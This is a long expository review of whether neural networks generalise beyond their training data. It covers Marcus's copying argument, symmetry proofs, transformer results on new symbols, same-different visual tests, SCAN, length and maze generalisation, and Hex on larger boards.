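The proof depends most on the input code. It works for one-hot codes and for any other code in which the letters are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, because the swap is then a reflection, which doesn't change sums of squares or the starting distribution. If the vectors are only linearly independent, Brugiapaglia and colleagues can prove indifference only for a learner that has no penalty and always finds a unique best set of weights, which they admit is unlikely in practice. They can still construct misleading inputs for such codes, but these include vectors that don't stand for any letter.

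The proof also extends to recurrent networks, which process the two letters one after the other with the same weights. If neither Y nor Z occurs in training, and there is no penalty on the input weights, a recurrent network has no systematic preference for YY over YZ, even though treating both positions alike might seem to help it detect a repeated letter.

When these conditions aren't met, the proof shows neither that a network will fail nor that it will succeed. If even one training word has Y as its second letter, the swap changes the data and the proof no longer applies, but the network may still have learned very little about Y. Tupper and Shahriari argue informally for a much broader claim than the one they prove, that any learner will fail unless it checks whether the two letters are identical or is made to treat them alike.

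### Elman's reply: new features and new uses

The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman replied to Marcus in 1998 in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted that networks behave this way but denied that it was a fault. In his view, "outside the training space" could mean two very different things. The first is a familiar item in a new role, as when a network trained on sentences with "boy" only as the subject is given one with "boy" as the object. The second is an input with a perceptual feature that never appeared in training. Elman thought that Marcus's examples were of the second kind.

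Animals, including people, fail in that situation too. Cats reared without horizontal stripes don't develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges, and Japanese speakers have difficulty telling *r* from *l*. A one-hot code makes every new word a new perceptual feature, as if each word of a language had its own sound frequency. Modellers choose such codes to make the outputs easy to interpret, or to make a task hard by removing any resemblance between items. Babies in an experiment, however, already have long experience of the features that make up its "new" sounds.

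Elman considered familiar items in new roles the more interesting problem, and he showed that a network could handle them. He trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. In his sample of 1,000 sentences, "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as a possible next word. "Boy" had shared other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network had come to represent all four words similarly. With much more training the prediction disappeared, because "boy" was common but never appeared as an object. Elman used a one-hot code to show that this kind of generalisation doesn't depend on how the words are encoded.

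Marcus answered that predicting "boy" after "talks to" is not a one-to-one function, because many words can follow, and that the network had stayed inside its training space. He had already trained Elman's kind of network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". People complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but the network did not. Training it beforehand on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help.

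That last detail weakens Elman's analogy with deprived cats, because the network had already met "blicket". The network that learned to invert all 16 strings but could not copy 1111 weakens it too. The analogy fits the original copying example well, since digit 4 had never been on, but lack of experience with a feature doesn't explain failures on features that occurred often in another task. For those cases Marcus offers simulations and an argument from output independence, but no theorem like Tupper and Shahriari's.

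### Changing the code or sharing the weights

If the problem lies in one-hot codes, a *distributed code* might solve it. This represents each item as a pattern over many units, some of which are shared with other items. Marcus accepts that this can help. A network with a separate unit for each speech sound cannot form the past tense of "rouge" if the word's last sound never occurred in the training verbs. If the network instead receives phonetic features that all appeared in other verbs, the word falls within its training space. But he suspects that English speakers could also cope with a sound that has a completely new feature.

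Sharing units isn't enough by itself. Tupper and Shahriari repeated their experiment with each letter represented by a random 26-bit pattern. The networks now rated YY and ZZ above 0.5, but they rated YZ and ZY just as highly. Apparently they had come to rate unfamiliar words higher without learning what made a word good. Brugiapaglia and colleagues report that distributed codes allowed partial generalisation in their experiments. How much a code helps seems to depend on whether the overlap between items is related to the rule.

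Mitchell and Bowers kept the code unchanged and removed training independence instead. They used a five-digit version of Marcus's task, training on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and testing on the 16 odd numbers. A fully connected network without hidden units got all the training items right but only 12% of the test items, averaged over 100 random starts. A convolutional network, which applies the same set of weights at every position, got all the items in both sets right.

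Shared weights work because every position contributes to the same update. When the network processes 01010, the second and fourth digits both move the weight from a digit to its own copy towards 1. The last digit uses that same weight, so the network also learns to copy it, although it was always 0 in training. The convolutional network can compute fewer functions than the fully connected one, and it generalises better because it cannot represent those that copy some digits and not others.

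This disproves the idea that no network trained by back-propagation can solve Marcus's task. It is weaker evidence that training can discover the rule, because Mitchell and Bowers built in the assumption that all positions are alike. They accept that this might look like a "convenient trick or hack" unless it works more widely, so they also applied it to the ABA and ABB patterns of the infant study. There they used one-hot codes for syllables, and the network shared weights across syllables as well as positions. The choice of what to share weights across is crucial. Brugiapaglia and colleagues' recurrent networks share weights between positions but still fail, because their task uses new letters, not just new positions.

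### When transformers handle new symbols

A transformer has a different built-in structure: *attention* layers, which compare the items in a sequence with one another and use the results to set how much each item contributes to the next step. Boix-Adserà and colleagues ask whether this is enough for a transformer to learn abstract rules from examples.

They describe a task by *templates*, which are strings with blanks. In the same-or-different task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. The training examples fill the blanks with symbols from one set, as in AA, BB and AB, and the test examples use new symbols, as in CC and CD. More complex templates can describe short computer programs with changing variable names, or puzzles from intelligence tests.

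Their main theorem is that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any task of this sort, provided that its answers are fixed labels, no string fits two templates, and the training data are plentiful and varied. The proof covers only the case where gradient descent adjusts the last layer of weights, all earlier weights keep their random starting values, and the width of the network tends to infinity.

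A network trained in this way answers according to how similar its internal response to the test string is to its responses to the training strings. Two test strings that are equally similar to each training string therefore get the same answer. In a multilayer perceptron with a one-hot code, the similarity between two strings depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with AA, BB or AB, so the network gives CC and CD the same answer.

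In a transformer, similarity also depends on comparisons *within* each string. Write 1 where two positions hold the same symbol and 0 where they don't:

| String | First with first | First with second | Second with first | Second with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The specific symbols no longer matter. CC relates to most of the training strings just as AA does, so it gets the label +1, and CD gets −1 for the same kind of reason.

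The theorem also gives a limit on the error. With high probability, the difference between the network's answer and the right one is at most

C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure, and *C* is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The variety of the data, ρ, is large when no single symbol turns up often. If the same-or-different task uses *m* equally common symbols, ρ is m/2. Going from 24 symbols to 2,400 would therefore shrink the second term tenfold, while adding more examples of the same 24 symbols would not shrink it. The theorem doesn't give a value for *C*, so it doesn't determine how many symbols are enough. In Boix-Adserà and colleagues' experiments, the networks began to generalise well only after a very large number of examples for such simple tasks, whereas people would need a handful.

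This result refutes the claim that networks trained by gradient descent can never extend a relation to new symbols. But it does not clearly refute Marcus, who argued that a learner needs some machinery for treating all instances of a variable alike. In the theorem, training does not change the attention layer, so the ability to compare symbols comes entirely from the network's design. Training only links the results of the comparison to labels. Adding one number per attention unit to strengthen the comparison of each symbol with itself cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. Architectures built specifically to compare or bind items take this idea further.

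Copying is harder for a transformer than judging sameness. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyze a network that consists only of an attention layer and must read one symbol and output the same symbol. The network represents each symbol as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. They prove that as the embeddings get longer, the start of training no longer reduces the error on symbols that never occurred in training, even though it still reduces the error on the training symbols.

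The cause resembles Marcus's silent input unit, and the effect is nearly the same, even though no single one-hot unit stays at 0 here. Long random embeddings are almost at right angles to one another. Each training symbol changes the weights only along its own direction, so training barely changes them along the direction of an unseen symbol. In experiments, copying also got worse as the embeddings grew. However, the theorem describes only the start of training, so it doesn't prove that the network could never learn to copy later.

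The remedy is again a shared weight. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add a trainable number *b* to each attention unit, which multiplies the whole embedding by *b* and passes the result on. Any training symbol that increases *b* improves copying for every symbol, just as increasing the single weight *w* did when the strings were numbers. With *b* added, the error on unseen symbols does start to fall.

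Pre-training may supply something similar. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to tell the pattern αβα from αββ. A version pre-trained on text did better than one that started with random weights. Some of the pre-trained model's attention units had developed strong links from each symbol to itself, much like the links the researchers had added by hand. They suggest that these links might explain the advantage, but they did not test this.

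### Rich and lazy learning

The transformer theorem assumes that only the last layer is trained, but in most real networks the hidden layers change too. In *lazy* learning, the internal representations stay close to their random starting values, while in *rich* learning they change a lot. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) presents a theory of how this difference affects multilayer perceptrons that judge whether two objects are the same. With rich learning, the networks develop internal representations of sameness and difference, learn the task from few examples, and are largely insensitive to irrelevant perceptual details.

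This challenges the view that simple networks can only memorise particular pairs of objects. But it cannot overturn the symmetry proof, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues' version holds however much the hidden layers' weights change during training. A multilayer perceptron with one-hot inputs and random starting weights cannot systematically tell YY from YZ in either regime. If a network in the rich regime does judge new objects correctly, it must violate at least one of the proof's conditions, most likely the one about the input code. Real objects share features such as colour and shape, and for such inputs, how a network trains may matter as much as its design.

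### What is proved, and for which learners

The results have different strengths, partly because some cover a whole course of training and others only its beginning:

| Learner | Task | Result | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one unit per digit and no hidden layer | Copy strings whose last digit was always 0 | The weight from the last digit never moves towards 1 | With hidden layers, Marcus has an argument and simulations |
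| Multilayer perceptron of any depth, random start, one-hot code | Judge sameness of symbols absent from training | Same average rating for identical and different pairs, however long training lasts | No result for most codes in which items share features |
| Recurrent network, random start, one-hot code | The same | The same | Only without a penalty on the input weights |
| Very wide one-layer transformer, last layer trained | Give the right fixed label to strings of new symbols | Error tends to zero as data become more plentiful and varied | No figure for how much data is enough |
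| Attention layer with very long embeddings | Copy a symbol absent from training | Error on that symbol does not begin to fall | Start of training only |

The negative results for multilayer perceptrons and recurrent networks assume random starting weights that favour no symbol over another. A network pre-trained on text doesn't meet this condition because it has already learned different things about different symbols, so the proofs do not apply to today's large language models. They also do not cover a small network whose inputs overlap in ways that are relevant to the rule. The only way to find out what such a network learns is to train and test it.

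## Small networks trained from scratch: new objects, new combinations, longer problems

Most experiments on small networks share one design. A researcher writes a program that generates all the examples, so there is no doubt about which rule they follow. The program leaves one kind of example out of the training set, such as those with a particular colour, word or length. The researcher trains a network on the rest, usually from random weights, and then compares its accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind with its accuracy on the kind that was left out. If it scores 99% on the familiar kind and 20% on the other, the network can do the task but has not learned the rule in a form that covers the new case.

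This control lets researchers trace a failure to a single change, which is rarely possible with text or pictures gathered from the internet. But these networks are trained only on squiggles or short commands, so their failures are weak evidence about systems trained on far more varied data.

A network can fail on new cases for several reasons. The input code may not let it apply what it learned to the new case, as with the one-hot codes in the symmetry proof. The network may have too few computing steps, since a network with ten layers does ten rounds of calculation however large the problem is. Or the training data may have contained a shortcut, a pattern that gave the right answers in training but is not the rule. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing the input code, allowing more steps, or choosing training data in which the shortcut fails.

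### New objects: are these two shapes the same?

Newborn ducklings can learn the idea of sameness from a single example. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) asks why convolutional networks struggle to learn it, even though they can tell similar dog breeds apart in photographs.

In one study, researchers trained nine convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on the 23 puzzles of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. In each puzzle, a hidden rule sorts line drawings into two classes. One rule is that the two shapes in a drawing are identical, and another is that the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Each network got a million drawings per puzzle. Even the best accuracy any network reached on each puzzle was lower for rules about sameness than for rules about position, and on some of the sameness puzzles it was barely above chance.

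The puzzles differed in their drawings as well as their rules, so Kim and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. They placed two small square patterns at random on a blank image, then labeled each image by whether the patterns were identical and by whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Networks learned to judge the arrangement almost at once in every run. When they had to judge sameness, accuracy stayed at 50% for a while and then jumped, or never rose. When the image was more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs were still at 50% after 20 million images.

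This depended on how much room there was to place the patterns, not on their variety. A 4-by-4 pattern can occupy 729 positions in an image 30 pixels wide and 31,329 in one 180 pixels wide. Enlarging the patterns from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels made no visible difference, although it raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another, so that a result of zero means a match. Each template works for any pattern but only for one relative arrangement, and a larger image has more possible arrangements. If this is right, the networks did more than memorise particular pairs. When the researchers put each pattern in its own image and ran both through copies of the same network, the difficulty disappeared. They concluded that ordinary convolutional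 networks lack a way to separate a scene into objects.

Part of the problem was the networks' size. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) reports that Christina Funke and Judy Borowski, of the University of Tübingen, raised accuracy on the sameness puzzle above 90% by increasing the network from six layers to 50. But they tested it only on drawings from the training distribution.

Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, examined whether a network could apply the same-different rule to drawings unlike those it had learned the rule from. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose convolutional layers had already been trained on photographs or sketches. They trained it further on 28,000 pictures of squiggles, then tested it on nine other kinds of shape.

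Their measure was not accuracy but the probability that a randomly chosen "same" picture gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen "different" one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is lenient, since it doesn't penalise a network that ranks the pictures correctly but puts the cut-off between "same" and "different" in the wrong place. A fuller version of the study, Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, gives these results for the best version of ResNet-50:

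| Test shapes | Score |
|---|---|
| New squiggles | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular, regular and open polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Polygons with lines two pixels wide instead of one; polygons beside scrambled copies | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Polygons in random colours; filled polygons; bent lines; arrows | 0.7 or less |

The less a test picture resembled the training pictures, the worse the network did. Nautilus reports that a thicker line reduced performance to barely above chance, which overstates the drop for this network.

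More varied training helped in some cases. When Puebla and Bowers trained networks on every kind of shape except one, scores on the missing kind generally rose, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines. They then trained networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four new ones. The networks did acceptably on rectangles and poorly on the other three, mostly because they rated different shapes as the same. Giving each shape its own image, as Kim and colleagues had done, didn't produce reliable generalisation either. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn sameness.

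Adam Santoro of DeepMind was more cautious. He told Nautilus that "absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence", and that researchers have to find the conditions under which a network learns a function.

### What pre-training and the choice of shapes change

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found conditions under which networks can judge whether new shapes are the same or different. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to compare them. But when trained from random weights on 6,400 pictures of squiggles, both networks stayed at chance on new squiggles.

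They then started from the weights of CLIP, a model pre-trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and trained further on one kind of shape at a time. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new objects of each kind, as the median of five runs:

| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
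| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Every row uses the same starting weights and the same rule. Whether the network applied the rule to new kinds of object depended on which objects it trained on, and training on the plainest ones worked best. One of the five runs on squiggles did much worse than the others, so even this combination wasn't fully dependable.

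Squiggles have no colour or texture, so a network trained on them can only compare their outlines. With coloured shapes, a network can do well without comparing outlines, because any two shapes that differ in colour count as different. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a vision transformer did this after they trained it from random weights on coloured shapes. It got 92.9% of new coloured pairs right, but only 62.6% when the researchers made the shapes plain grey. It also answered "same" for 86% of pairs that shared only their colour, compared with 15% of pairs that shared only their outline.

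The best network, the CLIP transformer trained further on squiggles, also did almost perfectly on most of Puebla and Bowers's shapes, but it labelled every pair of bent lines as "same". The "different" pairs of bent lines are mirror images. When Tartaglini and colleagues made mirror-image pairs of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6%. They suspect that pre-training taught the network to ignore reflection, since programmers often add flipped copies of images to the training data. Training on squiggles apparently left the network with a definition of "same" that includes mirror images.

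Other errors look more like limited precision. The network seemed to call two objects the same whenever its internal representations of them were similar enough. A threshold that worked for squiggles was too loose to distinguish two rectangles that differed slightly in height.

The result contradicts the broad claim that standard networks cannot learn a general relation of sameness. It doesn't show that they learn it as people do, because infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples. Some of CLIP's captions may also have contained words such as "same" and "different". *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) found that pre-trained vision transformers often process the objects separately before comparing them, and that a failure at either stage can block generalisation. A network can therefore fail on arrows because it represents them poorly, even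 if its method of comparison is sound.

Meta-learning is another remedy besides pre-training on photographs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) tested small convolutional networks like those of Kim and colleagues. With ordinary training these stayed near chance on most kinds of shape, but meta-learning on the same pictures brought a six-layer network to about 95% accuracy on most kinds absent from its training. The earlier failures therefore don't show that the architecture is incapable of learning the same-different relation.

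### New attributes: matrix puzzles

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, by Barrett, Hill, Santoro and colleagues, uses visual puzzles called Procedurally Generated Matrices, which combine several relations rather than only sameness. Each puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from eight candidates. Suppose the pictures in the top row contain one, two and three shapes, those in the middle row contain two, three and four, and the first two in the bottom row contain three and four. The answer is the candidate with five shapes, whatever the shapes are.

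The generating program represents this puzzle as a triple of *progression* (the relation), *shape* (the kind of object) and *number* (the attribute). There are five relations, two kinds of object (shapes and lines) and five attributes (size, type, colour, position and number), which give 29 workable triples. A puzzle can combine up to four of them. Harder puzzles also vary other attributes at random as a distraction.

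Because the program controls the triples, the researchers could decide exactly what to leave out of training:

| Test | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any triples | Any triples, with new pictures |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | The values in between |
| New pairs of triples | 360 of the 400 possible pairs | The other 40 pairs |
| New triples | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other seven |
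| New attribute | No relation governs the colour of shapes | A relation governs the colour of shapes |
| Extrapolation | The lower half of the values of colour and size | The upper half |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even on the neutral test, ordinary convolutional networks did only slightly better than a network that processed the eight candidates without the grid. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) reports that none of the networks were pre-trained and that a version of ResNet that scored each candidate separately reached 48%. The best design, the Wild Relation Network, has a built-in step that compares the pictures in pairs, and it reached 62.6%. Its accuracy improved when the researchers also trained it to name the relations and attributes involved, which probably explains the figure of just above 75% in DeepMind's summary.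 With this extra training, it chose the right answer 87% of the time when it named the correct relations and attributes, and 32% when it did not.

The Wild Relation Network coped with unfamiliar combinations and did notably well on values between those seen in training. It did worse when it had to extrapolate or apply a familiar relation, such as a progression in the number of shapes, to a new attribute such as size. This fits Marcus's account of generalisation inside and outside the training space.

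The two weak results may have different causes. The input code can represent a lighter shape, since brightness is just a number, but nothing in training determined what the network would do with larger numbers. For a new attribute, training may have made the network worse. When colour was never part of a rule and sometimes varied at random, a network that ignored the colour of shapes did just as well on the training puzzles and was less easily distracted. The test then required the colour information that the network had learned to ignore.

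Later designs did far better on the neutral test. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, reached 98.0% by combining the Wild Relation Network with a deeper way of comparing pictures and a new way of encoding magnitudes. The low original score was therefore due to the architecture. But a network can score 98% on familiar ranges and attributes without learning relations that apply to new ones. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) still treats this as an open problem. It compares four networks on a simplified version of the task and proposes that performance depends on the geometry of the internal representations the networks form for each rule.

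### New combinations: commands and actions

The matrix results suggest that networks handle new combinations better than new values. Language seems a good way to test this, because speakers constantly combine known words in new ways. Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this into a test called SCAN. It is an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

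| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

"Opposite left" means two left turns before the jump, and "thrice" applies only to the walk. Each model was a pair of recurrent networks. The first processed the command word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers, and the second produced the actions from that list.

When the researchers chose 80% of the commands at random for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Accuracy was still 93% after training on about 4% of the commands, but fell to 54% with 2%. Lake and Baroni point out that little in the test was new. Most commands join two phrases with "and" or "after". Even with the 2% sample, every simple phrase in the test had also occurred in training, on average eight times, so the network only had to join phrases it had already seen.

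They then tested a new verb. The training set contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but it contained other verbs, such as "walk" and "run", in every construction. The test used longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni wrote that the networks failed "spectacularly".

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains that the networks had memorised biases that exist in the training set. In training, "jump" is always a complete command, and JUMP always stands alone in the output. A network that treats the word that way makes no mistakes in training, and no training example encourages it to treat "jump" like "walk". The network in Elman's experiment had more evidence that "boy" was like "girl", because the two words had shared other contexts.

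What the test measures is therefore debatable. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. One could also object that a learner who has seen a word only on its own has no evidence that it is a verb, although people seem to assume that it is. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed this objection with tests in which every word was familiar from many contexts and only the combination was new, as in "jump around right". Recurrent networks generalised considerably more on these tests but, according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), still did not learn to combine words by rule.

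Later methods improved on the original scores by adding structure. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* reports much better results from an architecture that handles the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. This is close to separating a variable from its value, since a network that learns what "twice" does independently of any particular verb can apply it to every verb. Convolutional networks also beat recurrent ones on SCAN, but they made unsystematic errors, according to *Compositionality decomposed*. If they had mastered the rule for "around", they should have applied it correctly with every verb. Another remedy, meta-learning, changes the training instead of the architecture.

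### Longer sequences and the coding of position

Lake and Baroni also tested longer outputs. They trained networks on all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and tested them on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. All the words and simple constructions were familiar. The best network on this test got 20.8% right. The network that had done best across all their experiments got 13.8% right. Nearly all its correct answers were on the shortest test sequences, and all were for commands of eight or nine words, the same length as every training command that needed 20 or more actions. It failed on commands like "jump around left thrice", which has four words but needs 24 actions.

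Transformers have an additional problem with length. Attention compares items by content, regardless of their order, so designers usually add a *position code*, a set of numbers that marks each item's place.

In the simplest such code, each position has its own trainable list of numbers. If no training sequence has more than 20 items, the numbers for position 21 keep their random starting values. Marcus's copying network had the same problem with its fourth digit.

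An alternative is to encode the distance between two items, because short distances occur in sequences of every length. This solves the problem only for some tasks. For example, a transformer might have to read a string of letters followed by a marker, and then copy the string. If the string has 30 letters, the next letter to write is always 30 places back, and a network trained on strings of up to 20 letters has never had to fetch anything from that far away.

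A network can copy a string of any length by finding the letter it just wrote in the original string and writing whatever follows it. This works if no letter occurs twice, but if K is followed by M in one place and by R in another, the method doesn't determine which to write after K. A transformer should therefore extend copying to longer strings more easily when the letters don't repeat. More generally, it should extend a task to longer inputs when a fixed number of comparisons solves the task at every length and none of them refers to an absolute position or to a distance that grows. This only establishes that a suitable solution exists, and training may still produce one that works only for short strings.

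The difficulty of addition also depends on how many computing steps a network needs before it writes each digit. Changing 99,998 + 1 to 99,999 + 1 changes the first digit of the sum from 9 to 1. A network that writes the leftmost digit first must therefore work out every carry before it writes anything, and longer numbers can have longer chains of carries. If it writes the units first, the rule of addition is the same, but each new digit depends on only two input digits and one carry.

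### Larger mazes and more steps

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect of computing steps. They trained networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones, including larger mazes. In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze and must mark every pixel on the best path through it.

They compared a feed-forward network with a recurrent one. The feed-forward network passes the picture through a series of blocks of layers, each with its own weights. The recurrent network has a single block and feeds the block's output back into it several times. Both use small convolutional filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels, so information travels only one pixel per layer. A longer path therefore needs more layers before information about the exit can affect the marking near the entrance. The feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, but the recurrent network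 can repeat its block more times than it did in training.

The recurrent networks trained on small mazes for about six rounds. When they ran for more rounds, they solved larger mazes that feed-forward networks failed to solve.

The experimenters used a simpler task to test whether a deeper feed-forward network would have succeeded. For each position in a string of binary digits, the network had to output 1 if the number of 1s so far was odd and 0 if it was even. For example, 1011 gives 1101. They trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-digit strings. All fitted the training data well, but none got more than 53% of 40-digit strings or 27% of 44-digit strings right, and neither of these best scores came from the deepest network.

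This is probably because a feed-forward network learns different weights for every block, and training on short strings doesn't require the later blocks to carry on the same calculation. Distance can't be the reason, because information can easily cross 44 digits in 132 layers. A recurrent network has to use one operation throughout, so extra rounds continue the same calculation. Sharing weights between positions had a similar effect in Mitchell and Bowers's copying task.

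When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained both designs directly on the harder problems, the two did equally well, scoring more than 99% on the binary strings and more than 97% on the mazes. Feed-forward networks can therefore solve large mazes, but training on small mazes didn't lead them to a solution that also worked on large ones.

Recurrent networks also needed fewer rounds for smaller problems. Those trained on 44-digit strings for ten rounds solved every 16-digit string in the test after four, as one would expect from a method that works through the string step by step. But the experimenters designed the networks on the assumption that repeating the same small operation at every place and in every round would be enough. That assumption suits mazes and running totals better than problems whose steps differ.

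### Sorting the failures by cause

The remedies help to identify the causes, because a failure that disappears when the experimenter changes only one thing probably depended on it.

| Failure | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer with a separate code for each position meets a longer sequence | Input code | Training never changes the codes for the new positions |
| A feed-forward network fails on larger mazes | Too few steps of a repeatable operation | A recurrent network succeeds with extra rounds |
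| A network trained on coloured shapes fails on grey ones | Shortcut | It labels shapes of the same colour "same" even when their outlines differ |
| A network fails on "jump twice" | Shortcut, with no shared features in the code to counteract it | "Jump" was always a complete command in training |

Networks fail on longer SCAN commands for more than one reason. When Lake and Baroni reran the test and gave the networks the correct number of actions, accuracy for the best network on this test rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so many of its errors had come from stopping at the wrong point. No training command had required more than 22 actions, so always stopping by then caused no errors in training. Even with the correct length, accuracy fell from 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48. The network that had done best across all the experiments improved much less when given the length,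 from 13.8% to 23.6%.

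## Games: larger boards, altered layouts and the rule of Nim

Marcus's complaint about programs that can't cope with a different board size is harder to test than it sounds. Small networks trained from scratch usually produce their answers unaided, but game programs often combine a network with a search that tries out moves before playing one. A win on an unfamiliar board may therefore be due as much to the search as to what the network learned, and a weak opponent may also have helped.

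### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives each possible move a probability, and the *value*, a number from −1 to 1, predicts how the game will end for the player to move. A tree search then uses both. People programmed this search by hand, which is one reason Marcus denies that AlphaZero started from a blank slate.

The search runs many *simulations*. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest total of

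Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, *P* is the policy's probability for the move, and *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it. *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and the constant *c* sets the weight of exploration. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update *Q* for every move that led there.

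Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. An untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.1. The bonus shrinks as more simulations try a move, so their results eventually outweigh the policy's initial probability. But if the policy gives a winning move almost no probability, the search can go a very long time without exploring it.

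In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried. In training, its policy learns to match each move's share of the simulations, so a better search gives the network better examples, and the improved network then makes the search better. If the network's outputs are no better than guesses, this cycle produces little improvement.

### Making the network accept another board

Most of AlphaZero's layers are convolutional, and their 3-by-3 filters work on a board of any size. The fully connected layers just before the outputs tie the network to one size, because each unit in them has a separate weight for every point on the board. A unit that receives one number per point needs 81 weights on a 9-by-9 board and 361 on a 19-by-19 board, so a unit trained on the smaller board lacks 280 of the weights it needs on the larger one.

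This is an engineering limit, not a failure to generalise. Cazenave, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Polygames*, removed the fully connected layers. A convolutional layer can produce the policy, since it gives one set of outputs per point on a board of any size. For the value, *global pooling* reduces each layer of numbers to a single number, for instance by averaging over the whole board, whether the layer holds 81 numbers or 361. Their program also beat strong human players at Hex on a 19-by-19 board, a size many had considered too large for learning by self-play alone.

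Fujita solved the same problem with a vision transformer. A single network learned Connect 4, Othello and Gomoku (five in a row) together and came close to AlphaZero's strength.

### Hex on boards of five sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The game is well suited to transfer between board sizes because a small board is equivalent to a large one with extra stones already placed along the borders.

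In *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, Gao, Yan and colleagues built a network with 185,890 weights that work on boards of any size. Only one output, a forecast of the winner, needed further weights that depended on board size. The program switched this output off on boards of other sizes, leaving the policy and a separate value for each possible move.

They trained the network on games that MoHex 2.0, an existing Hex program, had played against itself. One version learned from 9-by-9 games and another from 13-by-13 games. Each then played MoHex 2.0 on five sizes of board without further training. Both programs ran 10,000 simulations a move, and they played every possible opening move twice, swapping sides. The table gives the win rates of the final version of each network:

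| Test board | Trained on 13 by 13 | Trained on 9 by 9 | Trained on 9 by 9, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 67.9% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| 10 by 10 | 72.5% | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| 11 by 11 | 76.4% | 65.7% | 70.7% |
| 12 by 12 | 75.7% | 58.0% | 67.4% |
| 13 by 13 | 74.9% | 54.1% | 63.5% |

The network trained on the large board did about as well on smaller ones, but a network trained on a smaller board did worse as the board grew. On the 13-by-13 board, the network trained on 9-by-9 games won 54.1%, against 74.9% for the network trained at that size. The 54.1% slightly overstates how well the smaller-board training carried over. Gao and colleagues tested ten versions saved at different stages of training, and eight of them lost more games than they won on the largest board.

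For the last column, they ignored the network's values and had the program judge positions as MoHex 2.0 does, by quickly playing them out with pattern-based moves. This lowered the win rate on the 9-by-9 board but raised it from 54.1% to 63.5% on the 13-by-13. The policy had evidently transferred better than the values, probably because a good move often depends on nearby stones, while the winner depends on the whole board.

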